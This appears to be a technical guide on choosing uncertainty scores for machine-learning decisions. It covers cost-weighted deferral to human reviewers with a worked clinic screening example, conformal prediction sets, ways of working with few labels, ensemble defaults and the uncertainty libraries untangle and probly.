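A team can choose an uncertainty measure by working backwards from what it will do with the score:

1. Name the action that a high score will trigger, such as sending a scan to a radiologist.
2. Write down the cost of each possible result, including the cost of the action itself.
3. Derive the ideal score, which is the one the team would use if it knew the true probabilities.
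4. List scores it can compute that approximate the ideal one.
5. Add cheap baselines: the top softmax probability, the margin between the top two probabilities, temperature scaling and random choice.
6. Compare all of them on data from the place of use, with the metric that fits the task.
7. Set the threshold on separate data.
8. Repeat the comparison when the inputs or the costs change.

The first three steps require no data, and they can already rule out a popular measure.

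### An example with unequal costs

Suppose a clinic screens for a disease and assigns a loss of 50 to a missed case, 1 to a false alarm, and 0.7 to a review that reveals the truth. If the model's probability of disease is *p*, declaring the patient healthy has an expected loss of 50*p*, and raising the alarm has an expected loss of 1 − *p*. The lower of the two is the model's total uncertainty under the clinic's loss. A review is worthwhile only if it exceeds 0.7.

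| Probability of disease | Loss if declared healthy | Loss if alarm raised | Saved by a review | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.995 | −0.45 | 0.03 |
| 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 0.08 | 4.00 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 0.50 | 25.00 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.69 |

The patient with a probability of 0.5 has the highest entropy, but the clinic should raise the alarm without a review, at an expected loss of 0.5. At 0.08, the alarm is also the better of the two immediate actions, but it would be false 92% of the time, so a review lowers the expected loss by 0.22. Reviews lower the expected loss for probabilities between 0.014 and 0.3. No threshold on entropy can reproduce this range, because any threshold that selects the patient at 0.08 also selects the one at 0.5.

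If the clinic has time for only a few reviews, it should choose the patients with the largest savings, starting here with the one at 0.02. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) proves this for any fixed number of reviews. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) covers the harder case of several reviewers with limited time.

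Reviewer errors can make raising the alarm immediately better than asking for a review. If the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time, whether or not the patient is ill, errors add 0.05 × (0.08 × 50 + 0.92 × 1), or about 0.25, to the expected loss from reviewing the patient whose probability of illness is 0.08. This brings the total to 0.95, compared with 0.92 for raising the alarm. Review is still better for the patient whose probability is 0.02, with an expected loss of 0.80 compared with 0.98 for raising the alarm.

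The clinic should also correct its alarm threshold before it judges what reviews add. A classifier that raises the alarm only above 50% would send home the patient with a predicted risk of 0.08, at an expected loss of 4. Lowering the threshold to about 2% would raise the alarm for this patient and reduce the expected loss to 0.92 without any review.

Yu and colleagues tested such rules on predictions of days when the Columbia River is warm enough to harm salmon. They assumed that a missed day costs 100, a false alarm 3 and a perfect review 1. An automatic rule that accounted for these costs, without any reviews, averaged 0.596 per day. Two hand-designed rules for choosing what to review did worse, at 0.814 and 1.244. A learned model that combined six kinds of uncertainty signal did better, at 0.567, and Chow's rule with the classifier's own confidence did best, at 0.416.

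The learned model was nevertheless slightly better at ranking errors, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.869. But a good ranking is not enough when the costs fix the threshold. The model had to classify the risk of a missed day as above or below 1% using only 1,195 examples, and it sent 44% of days for review, against 31% for Chow's rule. However, the learned model had the lower cost on six of the 12 classifiers.

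### From the decision to a first list of candidates

The table gives a starting point for six common decisions. "Proved" means the score is ideal by theorem or definition if the true probabilities are known. "Repeatedly observed" means several experiments support the score, and "contested" means experiments or arguments conflict. None of the scores in the table is proved to work in practice, because they all rely on a model's estimates.

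| Decision | Ideal score | First candidates | Metric | Main trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold an answer | Expected task loss (proved) | Total uncertainty for the task loss, or the top probability if all errors cost the same (repeatedly observed) | Total cost, or error rate at the planned coverage | Using entropy when errors have unequal costs |
| State calibrated probabilities | Actual frequency of the outcome among inputs with the same prediction (proved) | Temperature scaling (repeatedly observed) | Calibration error together with the log or Brier loss | Good calibration on average but not for a subgroup |
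| Flag unfamiliar inputs | Density ratio (proved) | A classifier trained on both kinds of input, if examples exist (repeatedly observed); otherwise mutual information, entropy and feature distances (contested) | AUROC for each kind of unfamiliar data | Tuning on one kind of shift and meeting another |
| Choose examples to label | Expected error reduction, for one label (proved) | Margin sampling, BALD and the zero-one epistemic measure (contested) | Accuracy after retraining, compared with random choice | Filling a batch with near-duplicates |
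| Route ambiguous cases to several people | Variation in the labels people would give (proved) | Average entropy of the ensemble members, or a single network's entropy (contested) | Rank correlation with disagreement in repeated labels | Mistaking a lack of training data for ambiguity |
| Collect data or accept the noise | Expected fall in loss from the available data, weighed against its price (proved) | A learning curve, or mutual information (contested) | Actual fall in test loss after a trial purchase | Treating the aleatoric estimate as a floor |

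Routing ambiguous cases to people makes sense if the aim is to collect several opinions. If one specialist is supposed to correct the model's mistakes, the relevant quantity is regret.

For deciding whether to collect more data or accept the noise, *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* recommends estimating how much a finite amount of new data would help, rather than how much unlimited data would. This requires simulating the new labels with the current model and often approximating how the model would learn from them. Both steps introduce errors that probably grow with the amount of new data.

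A team can avoid the simulation by using a learning curve. Suppose a model's test loss is 0.50 with 1,000 labels, 0.42 with 2,000 and 0.38 with 4,000. The second doubling reduced the loss by half as much as the first, so a third might reduce it by another 0.02, to about 0.36. If a unit of loss costs $1 and the model makes 500,000 predictions, that reduction is worth $10,000, which the team can compare with the price of 4,000 more labels. The curve only forecasts the benefit of more data of the same kind. To estimate the benefit of labels from a new hospital or for rare cases, the team would need to buy a trial batch.

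### When the aleatoric–epistemic split is unnecessary

Many decisions depend only on the average prediction. Suppose five networks all give one patient a 0.08 probability of disease. For another patient, four networks give 0.01 and one gives 0.36, which also averages 0.08. If a review reveals the truth, it saves 0.22 for each patient, so the clinic gains nothing from knowing how much the networks disagree.

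Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty matters when a remedy works on only one of them. More training data might settle the disagreement about the second patient but probably wouldn't change the first patient's probability. If a team would treat two inputs the same way when they have the same average prediction but different amounts of disagreement, it can use total uncertainty and doesn't need to separate the two estimates.

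If the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty matters, the team should check whether its two estimates lead to different decisions. Estimates as closely correlated as those in the benchmarks may select almost the same inputs. It may then be better to measure the remedy's effect directly, for example by sending a random sample of cases to a specialist and recording where the specialist improves on the model.

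### Comparing the candidates

The team needs data from where the system will be used because the rankings of measures often change between datasets. If the system will run for years, splitting the data by date imitates deployment better than splitting it at random. Yu and colleagues trained on days before 2011, calibrated on 2011 to 2014 and tested on later years. The water was harmfully warm on 70% of the training days but only 55% of the test days, a difference that a random split would have hidden.

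The task determines whether to spend more time comparing methods or measures. In an additional experiment with *probly*, Hofman and colleagues kept the trained networks fixed and changed only the measure. They found that total uncertainty from the log, Brier and zero-one losses was nearly interchangeable for deciding when to withhold answers. That holds for deep ensembles, but for one method whose networks share most of their layers, the area under the risk-coverage curve on ImageNet was 30% larger with the log loss than with the zero-one loss.

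The choice of measure mattered much more for detecting unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), inputs. With a deep ensemble trained on ImageNet, the AUROC on NINCO, a near-OOD dataset, was 0.85 with mutual information and 0.78 with the zero-one epistemic measure. A team should therefore compare several measures from the start for OOD detection, but for abstention it should compare methods first.

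Testing many candidates on one sample makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose ten rules all have a true error rate of 5%, and the team tests each on 400 accepted answers. If the results vary independently, the best of the ten will have an observed error rate of about 3.3% on average. The team can avoid this bias by setting the threshold on a second sample and measuring the final error rate on a third.

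After deployment, uncertainty scores may not change when conditions do. Hofman and colleagues simulated a stream of loan applications to a model that kept learning. An abrupt change in the kind of applicant briefly raised the estimate of epistemic uncertainty, but a gradual change left it largely the same. Regular checks for such changes therefore need newly labeled data.

A fallback can help until those labels arrive. Yu and colleagues requested a review for any day whose measurements were far from the training data. When they applied the system to ten other river stations, this rule flagged every day for review. Reviewing every day had the lowest cost at eight of these stations, but only if the reviewers made no mistakes and had unlimited time.

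### When a prediction set works better than a score

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. In the simplest version, split conformal prediction, a team takes a trained network and a calibration set of, for example, 99 labelled examples held out from training. The team records the probability the network gave to each example's correct label and finds the tenth-lowest of these values, say 0.15. The set for a new input contains every label with a probability of at least 0.15. If the network gives "cat" 0.70, "dog" 0.20 and "fox" 0.10, the set is "cat" and "dog".

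The guarantee requires the new example to be *exchangeable* with the calibration examples, which means that every ordering of the 100 examples is equally likely. The probability that the network assigns to the new example's correct label is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It is among the ten lowest, and so below the threshold, 10% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the network is inaccurate or badly calibrated, although a poor network usually produces larger sets. It can fail when the inputs change after calibration.

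A set is more useful than a score when someone can work with a shortlist, such as a doctor choosing tests to rule out the remaining diagnoses. It also suits people who care more about avoiding bad results than about the average result. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that well-designed sets contain all the information needed by someone who wants a result of a certain quality with high probability. That person should choose the action whose worst result across the labels in the set is least bad.

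The same rule can work badly when average loss matters, because a set doesn't give the probability of each label, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* points out. With a threshold of 0.15, the set for the clinic's patient at 0.08 contains only "healthy", so the clinic would send the patient home, at an expected loss of 4. The set for the patient at 0.5 contains both labels, and the worst-case losses are 50 for "healthy", 1 for an alarm and 0.7 for a review. The clinic would choose the review, although an alarm has a lower expected loss.

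Researchers are working on prediction sets that account for the losses from different errors. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) combines prediction sets with unequal losses and reviewers who make mistakes. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) derives the sets and the decision rule together to minimize the worst expected loss consistent with the coverage guarantee. But if a team has calibrated probabilities and knows the loss from each kind of error, calculating the expected loss is simpler.

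The guarantee is also an average over all inputs, so 95% coverage on nine tenths of the inputs and 45% on the rest still gives 90% overall. Hofman and colleagues examined this on MiceBone, a set of microscopy images with repeated labels. The simple rule above covered 90% of the labels, but only 74% of the images had a set that contained at least 90% of the annotators' votes. Another rule, APS, adds labels from the most probable down until their total probability reaches a calibrated level. It raised that share to 79%, but increased the average set size from 1.46 to 1.82 labels.

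### Working with few labels

A team with one label per input can measure errors, calibration and the accuracy of a retrained model, but not regret or ambiguity on individual inputs. Paplhám and colleagues acknowledge that their own evaluation has this limitation.

A second label for a random sample of inputs is enough to estimate average aleatoric uncertainty and average regret. Two independent labels for the same input differ with probability 1 − Σ *p*ₖ², where *p*ₖ is the true probability of class *k*. This probability equals the aleatoric uncertainty under the Brier loss. The share of pairs that differ therefore estimates the average aleatoric uncertainty, and subtracting it from the model's average Brier loss estimates the average regret.

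For example, if two people label each of 500 images and disagree on 12% of them, and the model's average Brier loss is 0.30, its average regret is about 0.18 (0.30 − 0.12), which is the most that better training could remove. The disagreement rate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The calculation doesn't show which images have the highest regret, and it treats the annotators' answers as the truth.

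When labels of any kind are scarce, simple corrections are safer. Temperature scaling fits only one number, whereas a learned error model needs many examples of errors. Yu and colleagues had 488 days for calibration, which included too few errors. They obtained another 707 examples by repeatedly training on earlier years and predicting later ones, so that no model made predictions for data it had been trained on.

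Prediction sets also become less dependable with fewer calibration examples. With 99 examples, actual coverage varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, depending on which examples the team draws. With 999, the standard deviation is about 1 point.

*Full conformal prediction* doesn't need separate calibration data. It retrains the model for each new input, once with every possible label, and keeps the labels that fit well enough. This takes far more computation and doesn't always produce smaller sets. *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model with little data easily fits whatever label it is given, so wrong labels enter the set. In the paper's tests on CIFAR-10 and a dataset of linked documents, full conformal prediction compared more favourably as the calibration set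 grew.

### The case for a default

A team that can't run a full comparison could start with a deep ensemble and total uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues found no method that was best at everything, but deep ensembles were consistently among the best across abstention, OOD detection and active learning. They also often predict better than single networks. Total uncertainty is the right kind of measure for ordinary abstention, and in several active-learning tests it did at least as well as epistemic uncertainty. The team can also save each ensemble member's predictions and calculate mutual information from them later with almost no extra computation.

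The main disadvantage is the computation needed to train and run several networks. For abstention, this extra computation may bring little benefit, since a single network was highly competitive on ImageNet. Total uncertainty also can't separate ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones, and an ensemble can miss errors that all its members share. If some errors are worse than others, the default measure also has to change, because the entropy of an ensemble's average prediction would rank the clinic's patients in the same unhelpful order as a single network's entropy.

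Hofman and colleagues suggest DDU as an alternative that takes less compute, because it needs only one slightly modified network. However, method rankings for OOD detection and active learning agreed only weakly in the CIFAR-10 tests by Paplhám and colleagues. A team that finds DDU good at flagging unfamiliar inputs should therefore test it separately before using it to choose examples to label.

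### Software for the comparison

Two open-source libraries make much of this testing easier. *untangle*, by Mucsányi and colleagues, adds uncertainty methods to image classifiers from timm, a collection of pretrained networks. It includes the methods and formulas from their benchmark, so a team can check whether a poor result comes from the method or the formula. It suits tests of abstention, calibration, OOD detection and label ambiguity on images, but lacks credal sets and conformal prediction.

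*probly* covers both of these as well as second-order distributions and calibration, and works with models from PyTorch, scikit-learn and Flax. It divides the work into four stages: modifying the model, representing its uncertainty, computing a score or decision, and evaluating the result. A team can change one stage and keep the others fixed, for example by comparing three measures on the same ensemble or replacing the ensemble with MC Dropout. The library also provides datasets with repeated labels, so a team can practise evaluations that it can't run on its own data.

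For language models, *probly* includes semantic entropy and input clarification. In one test by Hofman and colleagues, generating several answers at once cut the time for 20 answers per question from about 66 seconds to 10.

The evaluations they describe use general metrics such as accuracy, calibration error, AUROC and areas under curves. A team that considers some outcomes worse than others would have to add its own metric. For the clinic, that means adding up the penalties for every missed case, false alarm and review on a labelled test set, and choosing the rule with the lowest total.
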